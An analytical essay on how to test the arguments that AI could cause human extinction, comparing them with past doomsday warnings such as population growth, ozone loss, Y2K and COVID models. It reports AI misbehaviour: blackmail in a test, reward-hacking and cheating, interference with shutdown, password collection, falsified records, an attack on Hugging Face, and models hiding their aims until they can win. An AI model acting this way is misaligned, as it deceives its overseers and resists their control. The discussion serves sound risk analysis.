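The cookie comparison is flawed because a colleague who wanted to poison the office could do it today, but an AI that wanted to take over could not. In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a point-by-point reply on a web forum, S.K. observes that no known AI could take over or survive without people. A model with terrible aims would therefore gain nothing by acting on them yet.

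Suppose, for illustration, that you think present training is equally likely to give models dangerous or harmless aims. You expect a model with dangerous aims to behave well in 98% of ordinary conversations, because misbehaving wouldn't help it, and a harmless model to do so in 99.9%. Seeing a model behave well in one conversation would lower your probability of dangerous aims from 50% to about 49.5%. A thousand such conversations would lower it almost to zero if they were independent, but they aren't, because a model with a good reason to hide its aims in one conversation has the same reason in the next.

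Barnett and his colleagues stress that millions of people talk to AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. This is much weaker evidence than one might expect from so many users, but it is still decent evidence against crude dangerous aims, the kind a model would act on without waiting for a good opportunity.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat bad behaviour by AI models as evidence for their theory of "alien drives". Their supplement lists six cases, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say the list looks just like what the theory predicts. If so, they need to accept that the absence of such cases would have counted against it. Suppose researchers had a 60% chance of catching a model blackmailing somebody by 2025 if the theory was true, and a 30% chance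 if the rival view was true. Catching one would double the odds in favour of the theory, while catching none would cut them by about 43%.

So the theory is testable, and Barnett and his colleagues go too far when they call it unfalsifiable. Their complaint about how its defenders treat evidence is much stronger, because it is unfair to count every scandal in favour of a theory and then dismiss good behaviour as uninformative.

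### Alien drives or human ones?

Barnett and his colleagues say that all six cases are distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler, whom Grok impersonated, was a person. S.K. replies with a stranger example: OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. also points out that Grok had only been told not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and few people would respond to that instruction by impersonating Hitler.

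These are better examples of alien behaviour than blackmail is. But nobody predicted spirals, and a theory that predicts only that something strange will happen is too easy to confirm.

S.K. adds that human drives in an AI would be little comfort, because people have committed genocide. That is true, but it supports the claim that AI is dangerous while giving up part of the book's argument. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay wrote that a superintelligent human would be dangerous too, and another replied that this was no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. An AI with human motives might well seize power, but human rulers usually want subjects. Evidence that AIs have human drives should therefore make people worry more about disempowerment and somewhat less about extinction.

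Barnett and his colleagues also claim that Yudkowsky and Soares only explain evidence after the fact and never make clear predictions. Defenders sometimes answer that MIRI predicted that modern models would cheat. A commenter on the same forum objects that researchers had seen this kind of cheating before MIRI existed. In an experiment published in 1998, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. A Lego robot described in a 2004 paper earned its reward by staying on a track, so it kept driving forwards and backwards along one straight stretch.

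MIRI deserves little credit for predicting what engineers already knew, but it has a better claim to credit for predicting that AI systems would resist shutdown. Omohundro made that prediction in 2008, and MIRI adopted his argument years before Palisade Research saw some models interfere with a shutdown. It is therefore unfair to say that the theory has never predicted anything correctly, but its successful predictions are few and came without dates or numbers.

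### Does training produce what developers train for?

The two sides also disagree about Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison between training and evolution. Barnett and his colleagues note that natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life, whereas training directly changes every number in a model. They think training is more like upbringing, and people who grow up where everyone condemns lending money at interest reliably come to condemn it too.

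A commenter replied that developers choose a fairly simple rule for scoring the model and another for adjusting it, rather than choosing those numbers one by one. Both rules would fit easily into DNA. On this view, developers have much less control than the comparison with upbringing implies.

Researchers can test whether developers get what they train for by measuring how well a model's training predicts its behaviour in new situations. OpenAI's July incident partly supports each side, because the agents' cheating was fairly predictable from what training had rewarded but was not what the company wanted. Barnett and his colleagues write that "you do get what you train for", but this is reassuring only if developers know what they are rewarding.

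### Replies that work and replies that protect the theory

Yudkowsky has long argued that people can predict an outcome without predicting the path to it. In an early essay, collected on the site Read the Sequences, he writes that "not knowing the actions, we can justifiably know the consequence". He and Soares apply this to the future in the introduction to their book, quoted in a forum post titled *Book review*. They think it is very hard to predict when something will happen or who will do it, but relatively easy to recognise that it is physically possible and that somebody will therefore do it one day.

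This is a good answer to anyone who demands the exact method by which AI would kill people. Physicists often make such predictions. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is less than one in a quintillion. Physicists can be this confident because they have measured the decay of huge numbers of similar atoms, but nobody has measured even one superintelligence. The "easy" prediction is also only that somebody will build a superintelligence. The claim that everyone would then die is separate, and the comparison with physics doesn't make it easy to predict.

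Even if the reply is right, a theory should still predict some of what happens along the way. Climate scientists can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day in 2100, but a model that gives a temperature for 2100 also gives one for 2040. Similarly, a theory that training gives AI alien preferences should help people guess which tests next year's models will fail.

Another reply is that theory can support a claim about a machine nobody has built. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called it "silly" to answer a logical argument about future systems by pointing to the lack of empirical evidence. Some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable models, so its absence today proves little. This is right in principle, since an engineer can calculate that a bridge would collapse under a certain load without building it. But the engineer uses equations that others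 have checked on thousands of beams, and nobody has equations of that quality for predicting what an AI will want. Barnett and his colleagues would accept the engineer's calculation, so this reply doesn't answer their complaint.

Defenders also say that the safety of superintelligence is just as untested. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who reviewed the book sceptically, argues that uncertainty about the future counts against extreme confidence in either doom or safety. This is a good argument against anyone who is sure that all will be well, but it also counts against the book's unqualified title. The reply denies that the book asks readers to be more than 90% sure of its title. That more modest claim is easier to defend but also harder to refute, so readers should know whether they are judging it or the title itself.

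Even critics accept that waiting for complete proof would be a mistake. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. This is a reason to act on less than proof, but it doesn't make the existing evidence any stronger.

The reply that most protects the theory is S.K.'s suggestion that AIs may not attack until they know they can win. This is plausible, but it means that a dangerous AI and a harmless one would behave alike until the attack, so good behaviour would not show that an AI is safe. Testing the theory would then require other kinds of evidence. Researchers might learn to read a model's aims from its internal activity, or they might convince a model that it could safely take over and see what it does. They could also study weaker models, which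 are worse at hiding things.

### How *AI 2027* has scored

Some people who fear extinction have made their predictions easy to check. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI's progress almost month by month, with figures. Its forecasters have since graded it themselves by comparing measurable quantities in the scenario, such as benchmark scores and company revenues, with what had happened. They found that progress in 2025 was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and in August 2026 they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

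At 65% of the scenario's pace, a development it places two years after publication would take about 37 months instead of 24 and arrive in May 2028. At 90%, it would arrive in July 2027. Progress was slower than the scenario predicted, but not by much for a forecast that many readers dismissed as science fiction. The forecasters chose the measures and scored the results themselves, so their figures could be somewhat generous. However, anyone can repeat the exercise, and a score of 10% would have counted heavily against their forecast.

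Accurate predictions of AI capability are little evidence about whether people will die, as *AI 2027* shows. The scenario has two endings. In one, the leading company keeps racing and its AI kills everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down, regains control of its AI, and people survive. The endings share a history until the autumn of 2027, so every prediction that the forecasters have graded so far fits both equally well. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive in 2028 and follow instructions could have predicted the same benchmark scores.

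The score is evidence about how soon the danger might come. Suppose it raises your probability that somebody builds a superintelligence within ten years from 40% to 60%, and you still think there is a 20% chance that everyone dies if they do. Your probability of extinction in that period rises from 8% to 12%, only because you now think a superintelligence is more likely to be built. To change the 20%, you would need evidence about AI's goals and whether people can control it.

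### Observations that should change people's minds

Such evidence has to be more likely if a step in the argument is true than if it is false. Axios lists the abilities AI would need to improve greatly before people could lose control of it: planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Researchers can measure all of these before anyone builds a superintelligence. The table adds observations about AI's aims and the later steps of the argument.

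| Step in the argument | Should raise belief in the danger | Should lower it | Seen by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own development | Improvements keep coming faster as AI does more of the research | Progress slows even though AI does more of the research | Partly raised: METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but AI still needs people to direct the research |
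| Training produces unintended aims | A model pursues the same unintended aim in many settings, even when this costs it reward | Researchers can identify a model's aims and use them to predict what it does in new settings | Mixed: OpenAI's agents broke rules to get a passing score, but nobody has shown that they had a lasting hidden aim |
| AI resists shutdown and gathers resources | Resistance survives clear instructions and grows with capability | Clear instructions stop it, and more capable models resist less | Mixed: some models interfered with shutdown and OpenAI's agents collected passwords, but some agents agreed to end their own runs |
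| AI deceives the people overseeing it | Models behave worse when they think nobody is watching | Models behave the same whether or not they can tell it is a test | Slightly raised: some agents falsified records, mostly to fool an automatic scorer |
| People can't stop it | An AI keeps running although its developer is trying to stop it | Developers notice and stop unauthorised activity within hours | Mixed: OpenAI missed the activity for days, but could stop the runs once it knew |
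| Fixes don't work on better models | A problem returns in more capable models after developers have fixed it | The same fix works for several generations of models | Not yet: too little time has passed since the July incident |
| Everyone dies | Machines can run power stations and chip factories without people | Machines still depend on people after years of automation | No: AI still depends on people, and RAND found extinction immensely hard to bring about |

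The evidence has changed most on speed. The evidence on AI's aims is much harder to interpret, because the July attack fits both a theory of alien drives and the simpler explanation that training rewarded cheating. A useful test would be to remove the reward for cheating and see whether the behaviour stops, and OpenAI's changes to its training since July are a step towards this. If future agents still attack outside systems when they have nothing to gain from it, the simpler explanation will seem much less likely. If they and more capable models stop, people who expect alien drives should lower their estimates.

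Barnett and his colleagues inadvertently offer another test. They argue that AI will pass through a long middle stage in which it can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They compare this to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect people to notice and correct problems during that stage. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the corrections to fail once AI becomes powerful enough. If developers' fixes keep working through several years of the middle stage, that should count heavily against the book, even though no superintelligence will have existed.

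Researchers may not have long to make some of these observations. S.K. thinks the best models can probably recognise a test already, and as they get better at it, good behaviour in tests will become weaker evidence of safety. Both sides would learn more if they wrote down now what they expect the next few generations of models to do.

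## What happened to earlier warnings of catastrophe?

To judge a warning of a disaster that never came, you need evidence about what would have happened if nobody had acted. That evidence is much better for some famous warnings than for others.

### Population

The best-known scientific date for doomsday, Friday, 13 November 2026, has passed. In *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that the human population would approach infinity on about that day "if it grows as it has grown" over the previous two thousand years.

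Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until crowding stops them. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues thought people might do the opposite, because people can communicate and cooperate. More people would find more ways to overcome natural limits, so the growth rate would itself rise with the population. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and got:

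*N* = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

*N* is the population and *t* is the year. As *t* approaches 2026.87 (mid-November 2026), the bracket shrinks towards zero and *N* grows without limit. In ordinary exponential growth the doubling time is fixed, but in this formula it is always about half the time left until doomsday. The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way.

| Start of year | Population by the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
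|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the formula predicted world population better than most demographers did through the 1970s and 1980s, and the real population fell below its curve only around 1993. But the formula assumed that the growth rate would keep rising, and the rate had peaked at about 2.3% in 1963 and then declined, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. By 1993 the formula required growth of about 2.9% a year, roughly twice the real rate. The totals still matched because the real population had earlier been slightly above the curve. A forecast can therefore look accurate for decades after its central assumption has failed.

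Von Foerster didn't believe the literal prediction. *Time* (1960) reported that he was using the equation to draw attention to the dangers of accelerating population growth. The predicted date, 13 November, was his birthday. He and his colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population, which would at first mean halving the birth rate. Possible methods included heavy taxes on families with more than two children.

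In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and 1980s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now" (quoted in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity*, 2026). This was a prophecy, since he said that nothing could prevent the deaths. Famines in those decades killed millions of people, not hundreds of millions. In 1971, according to *Population decline*, Ehrlich also predicted that by 2000 the United Kingdom would be a group of impoverished islands with 70 million hungry people. By then it had about 59 million people, and its doctors were more worried about obesity than hunger.

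Farmers prevented the famine by growing much more food. New high-yield wheat was already spreading through India and Pakistan when Ehrlich's book appeared in 1968, so the book did not start the increase.

Population growth instead slowed because parents tend to have fewer children when most survive, and because women's education, city life and contraception reduced births further. Dean Spears, an economic demographer at the University of Texas, explains in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that the population had shot up because sanitation, nutrition and medicine kept more children alive, not because people were having many more of them. That increase could happen only once. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told Tiroler Tageszeitung, in *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, that people almost everywhere say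 they want about two children. In his view, humanity therefore already had a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for regulating population.

It is harder to say whether the warnings helped. SciTechDaily writes that the world began to do what von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended. The birth rate did fall, but this doesn't show that anybody was following their advice. Governments had also begun to act before Ehrlich's book. *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health* describes how President Lyndon Johnson sent wheat to India in 1966 on condition that it speed up an already vigorous family planning campaign.

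The general fear of overpopulation did produce policies, whatever these two publications added to it. The American Economic Association (2017) reports that 40 countries had explicit policies to reduce fertility by 1976. Economists disagree about how much these policies lowered it. Pritchett (1994) found in *Desired fertility and the impact of population policies* that the number of children women said they wanted accounted for 90% of the differences in fertility between countries, and that family planning programmes added little. Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994) agreed in *The Impact of Population Policies* that social and economic conditions mattered greatly, but disputed that the programmes' effect was small. De Silva and Tenreyro (2020) simulated the decline with and without population policies in *The Fall in Global Fertility*, and concluded that fertility would have fallen much more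 gradually without them.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. De Silva and Tenreyro mainly credit policies that changed people's ideas of how large a family should be. Such policies would work by changing the number of children women want, which is what Pritchett found to matter. The wider alarm most likely hastened a decline in birth rates that was coming anyway. It also did serious harm. India forcibly sterilised people between 1975 and 1977, and China introduced its one-child policy in 1979, though Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without either.

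### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. They had no measurements of damage. They reasoned that CFCs are too stable to break down near the ground, so the gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because the reactions leave it unchanged. If companies went on making CFCs, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

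Manufacturers objected that ozone depletion was only a theory, and the estimates were indeed unsteady. Between 1979 and 1984, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual global loss from about 16% to between 2% and 4%. Then in 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had dropped by roughly a third each spring, which no model had predicted. The warnings were broadly right about the chemistry but left out the reactions on icy clouds that made the damage over Antarctica far worse.

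Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It originally required them only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but later amendments phased out these chemicals almost completely. Chlorine levels in the stratosphere have been falling since the late 1990s. Scientists advising the UN expect ozone to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

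Researchers also have a good idea of what would have happened if people had ignored the warning. In 2009 a team led by NASA's Paul Newman simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and people in cities such as Washington would have burned after about five minutes in the summer sun. The 3% is an assumption, and somebody might have developed substitutes without a treaty. But scientists have checked the simulation's chemistry against decades of measurements, both while ozone was falling and since it began to recover.

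### The year 2000 computer fault

Programmers once saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read "00" as 1900. In the late 1990s experts warned that banks, power stations and telephone networks could fail on 1 January 2000 if companies and governments didn't repair their systems. Some went further, including Edward Yardeni, a well-known Wall Street economist, who put the chance of a global recession at 70%.

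By the usual estimates, companies and governments spent $300 billion or more on repairs for the year 2000 computer bug. The failures that followed were small. A system that processed images from American spy satellites broke down, and a British hospital laboratory told more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The Y2K fault was real. Shop terminals had begun rejecting credit cards that expired in 2000, and engineers who set computers' clocks forward saw programs fail. But Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less to fix it than the United States or Britain, and had few serious problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin cited such cases, along with schools and small firms that had made few preparations, in arguing that much of the spending was wasted.

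Defenders of the repair effort reply that these countries relied less on old custom software, bought many of their programs from American companies that had already fixed them, and could start late because others had worked out how to do the repairs. This is all true, so we can't tell from countries such as Italy what would have happened if nobody had done anything. Their experience still shows that many organisations could safely have waited for minor systems to fail and then mended them. Repairing the systems that ran banks and power grids was sensible, but the global collapse that some people predicted was probably never likely.

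### The first COVID-19 models

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody acted against the new coronavirus. With limited measures, such as isolating the sick and protecting the elderly, it projected about 250,000 and at least 1.1 million. Britain locked down a week later. By summer it had recorded roughly 40,000 deaths, and some people cited the gap as proof that the model was wrong.

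This was unfair, because the larger figure assumed no government measures, but governments had acted. But the gap between the projection and the death toll doesn't show how many lives lockdowns saved. The projection also assumed that people would go on behaving as usual, which Ferguson's team called unlikely. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone records to compare American businesses on either side of boundaries where the rules differed. Visits had fallen by 60%, mostly because people were afraid and stayed at home. Legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall.

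Sweden never ordered its people to stay at home. At the death rate projected for Britain if nothing were done, about 80,000 Swedes would have died, but roughly 10,000 died of Covid-19 in 2020. Sweden's death rate was still far higher than Norway's. Sweden did impose some restrictions, so it isn't a clean test, but it suggests that voluntary caution and moderate rules can prevent a large share of the deaths projected if nothing is done.

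The projection implied that nearly 0.8% of Britons would die, which wasn't absurd. Peru, with a much younger population, eventually lost more than 0.6% of its people despite a strict lockdown. The model was probably about right on how dangerous the virus was, but it assumed that people would take no precautions of their own, which was never going to happen. The frightening projections may have caused some of this voluntary caution by helping to persuade people to stay at home.

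### The doomsday conference in Vienna

On 12 and 13 November 2026, researchers marked von Foerster's date with a conference in Vienna. The organisers' announcement, Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, promised to discuss both the value of such predictions and "the nonsense in them". Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that participants cited warnings about the ozone layer and the pandemic as ones that had helped. The reporter, not the conference, concluded that a warning can prompt useful action if it shows credible consequences and a way to prevent them.

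The ozone warning, the pandemic models and the computer fault fit this rule very well, but Ehrlich's book doesn't. He told readers that no crash programme could prevent the famines of the next two decades, yet *Population decline* says his book energised a generation of biologists to study how to regulate human fertility. His readers evidently still found something to do about population growth.

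The rule also doesn't show whether a warning is true. Because the consequences sounded credible and the remedy was clear, people spent billions of dollars preparing computers that might have needed only a quick repair in January 2000. A warning needs evidence for its claims as well as a remedy that people can carry out.

### Does it matter that every past doomsday failed?

Many people who doubt that AI will kill everyone say they have heard such warnings before. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* describes practising hiding under a school desk from Soviet missiles, then living through predictions of nuclear winter and climate disaster. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* gives a similar list and jokes that the demand for technological apocalypses greatly exceeds the supply. Both accept that earlier predictions can't settle whether AI will end humanity. The Palladium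 article says each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately.

The items on such lists didn't all fail in the same way:

| Warning | Why the disaster didn't happen |
|---|---|
| Infinite population | It was never going to happen, because the growth was temporary |
| Famine killing hundreds of millions | Farmers grew more food, mostly for other reasons |
| Loss of the ozone layer | Governments acted on the warning |
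| Collapse of computer systems | Partly repairs, partly exaggeration |
| 510,000 British deaths in an unchecked epidemic | Government measures, voluntary caution and later vaccines |
| Nuclear war | It hasn't happened so far, but the weapons still exist |

Only the first case was plainly a false alarm. The ozone layer is a reason to heed warnings, and nobody yet knows how the last case will end.

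Some predictions also count as failures only because the worst version didn't come true. *Palladium* describes how, after the First World War, thinkers across the West feared that another war with deadlier weapons would destroy civilisation. Civilisation survived, but the Second World War killed perhaps 70 million people.

A deeper problem with using the record against predictions of extinction is that nobody would be left to record one that came true. Historians call this distortion survivorship bias, and philosophers call it an observation selection effect. If 1,000 planets like Earth each faced ten dangers in turn, and each danger had a 10% chance of killing everyone, about 350 planets would survive all ten. Historians on those planets would find ten warnings of extinction that hadn't come true, and they might conclude that such warnings are always wrong, even though each warning of a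 10% risk was correct.

The record still has some value. If the dangers had been imaginary, all 1,000 planets would have survived instead of 350. Some philosophers think survivors should therefore be somewhat more inclined to believe that the dangers were small. Others think survival is no evidence either way, since survivors couldn't have observed anything else. Even on the first view the evidence is modest, because survival cuts the odds that the dangers were real only to about a third of what they were.

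The selection effect doesn't explain why predictions of lesser disasters failed. Many people would have survived to record Ehrlich's famines or a banking collapse in January 2000, so those failures count in full. They count most against confident predictions. If ten independent warnings each give a 10% chance of disaster, there is a 35% chance that none of the disasters happens. If each gives a 90% chance, that falls to one in ten billion.

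The record therefore supports assigning a low initial probability to predictions of catastrophe by a particular date, and raising it only for evidence about that specific danger. This applies to claims that AI will kill everyone by 2030. It applies much less to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because nobody has built a superintelligence.

Von Foerster's mistake is also relevant to AI forecasts. The economist Javier Birchenall, who reassessed the 1960 paper in *Science* in October 2026, thinks its mathematics was sound but that it treated a temporary pattern as a universal law. *Tiroler Tageszeitung* quotes him as applying the same caution to AI, saying that present rates of progress may be real and important without inevitably leading to endless acceleration. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought more people would produce faster growth and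 so still more people. Recursive self-improvement is the same kind of loop, with AI in place of people. The population loop had probably been real for centuries, and it broke when parents began to want fewer children. Someone who forecasts an intelligence explosion should therefore say what might break the loop, such as a shortage of computing power, as well as how fast it is running now.

Neither von Foerster nor Ehrlich was a demographer, and demographers were among their critics. *Science* published letters calling the 1960 paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and *Attending to history in climate change–demography research* notes that Ansley Coale implicitly criticised Ehrlich's book in his 1968 address as president of the American demographers' association. Many of the people warning about AI, by contrast, are leading researchers in the field, which makes the population scare a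 poor guide to AI. But these researchers' expertise is in building AI, and doesn't extend to everything the argument depends on, such as how governments would respond.

### Is AI like the ozone layer?

People who want action on AI have reason to like the ozone comparison. In both cases scientists started from theory, before anyone could point to damage. The companies that made the product had a lot of money at stake, and the remedy required rival countries to cooperate. Governments also signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had finished proving that CFCs caused the hole.

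But instruments had shown governments the ozone loss years before it could have become a global disaster, and the loss was reversible. There is no equivalent measure of the danger from AI. Researchers can measure how quickly models improve and how often they break rules, and the attack on Hugging Face was a visible warning of a sort. But nobody knows how these measurements relate to the chance of losing control, whereas chemists could calculate how much ozone a given amount of chlorine would destroy. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the decisive damage from AI might come quickly and be irreversible.

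CFCs were also easier to give up. A small number of companies made most of them, and the largest, DuPont, came to support a phase-out as it developed substitutes, so refrigerators kept working. Several governments think that a rival with more advanced AI would dominate the world, but none thought that about CFCs. Cheating was also easy to detect, because CFCs spread through the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that the level of one banned gas was falling too slowly. Within about a year they had traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, and emissions then dropped. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the air, but it needs many thousands of specialised chips and a large supply of electricity, which inspectors could look for.

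## What effects do extinction warnings have?

A warning can do good or harm whether or not it is true. The ozone warning led to a treaty, while the alarm about overpopulation contributed to forced sterilisation in India. Critics say the warnings about AI distract from harms AI already causes, advertise the companies that build it, push frightened people towards despair or violence, and may teach AI systems to misbehave. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

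### Distraction from present harms

In June 2023, a few weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial asking people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article that disputes the editorial, quotes it as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Swoboda and colleagues report that Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch also wanted people to concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called talk of an existential threat a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI.

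Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether extinction warnings make people care less about AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't pick whichever result looked best afterwards.

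Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT was used to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

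The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Change when first measured | Change in the third and largest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
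| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses at once, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that looked like distraction, narrowly missed significance and disappeared when they repeated the measurement with more people. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

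A forum post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, says this study shows that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Her caution is justified because the experiments measured people's opinions after they had read five headlines, not after years of such coverage. They also didn't test whether extinction stories take space from other stories, as when a newspaper puts one on its front page instead of a story about biased hiring software.

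### Money, laws and votes

Foundations have limited money, and legislatures have limited time. Extinction warnings could therefore draw both away from present problems, even if no voter cared any less about those problems.

Swoboda and his colleagues looked for signs that extinction warnings distract from AI's current harms and found few. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He objected that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might do as much damage. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Public interest in AI ethics, judging by Google searches, had held steady or grown, and organisations working on it were still getting funding.

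These examples are evidence against the idea that lawmakers have forgotten AI's present harms. But funding for AI ethics, though steady, might have been higher if nobody had talked about extinction. Swoboda and his colleagues also accept that there may be some trade-offs. Removing biased and abusive material from training data, for example, could be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but nearly useless to someone worried about a takeover. Risto Uuk, one of the co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so he is not a neutral judge of this question.

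Some campaigners who take extinction seriously complain that the warnings hardly move the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. The aim was to find what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative.

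Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction did worst overall, and came last or second to last in most groups of respondents. Trippenbach and his colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and respond best to dangers they can connect to their own lives. They point out that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved the public, but that many of its viewers had lived through a world war and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

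The test only ranks messages, so extinction messages may still persuade some people, even though they are less persuasive than messages about jobs. People may also misjudge what would get them to act. In focus groups run by the same researchers, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely thought of the threat to those jobs as political. Still, if messages about jobs and children are this much more persuasive, talk of extinction is unlikely to have crowded those concerns out of people's minds.

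The test also took place 11 months before the warnings of September 2026, which did reach politicians. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the "political scrambling" that followed Coxon's resignation, and finds it odd because the claims were not new. *Big bang, low bar* notes that people were discussing extinction in the White House and 10 Downing Street in 2023. The difference in 2026 was that employees of a leading AI company were making the claims so bluntly and under their own names. But Coxon's post can't explain everything that employees did that year, since more than 1,300 of them had signed the letter about slowing AI development in July, two months before he resigned. It is also hard to attribute what companies and governments did in the autumn to the warnings, because the attack on Hugging Face only weeks earlier had given them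 a reason to act that didn't depend on a forecast.

### Do the warnings sell AI?

A company that says its product might kill everyone is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and investors may notice the second claim more than the first. Ball thinks the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on the public. In his view, technology companies have spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and the warnings build on that myth by implying that AI is dangerous because its makers are geniuses. He complains that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best.

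Ball's complaint about journalists is fair, but his history is less convincing. AI companies may have used the story that AI will end humanity, but they did not invent it. In 1965, half a century before OpenAI existed, I. J. Good wrote about machines that surpass people, and Ball himself mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's warnings.

Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, the year the one-sentence statement was published. The warnings could have attracted some of that money, but Swoboda and his colleagues think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 caused both the investment and the alarm. They add that executives in dangerous industries usually play down the danger, as tobacco companies did. The comparison is imperfect because calling AI dangerous also makes it sound capable,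 while the risk of lung cancer didn't make cigarettes more attractive to buyers.

Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped using the model responsible and delayed some of its training. A company that valued danger only as publicity would have had little reason to do this. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems, so it might have acted to protect itself from lawsuits and bad press. The mild wording of Anthropic's prospectus is stronger evidence that the warnings aren't advertising.

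The advertising theory fits some of the speakers badly. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, Coxon had just given up his job, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the product. Yudkowsky and Soares do have interests of their own, since they have a book to sell and run an organisation that depends on donors who share their fears, but these interests wouldn't lead them to promote AI companies.

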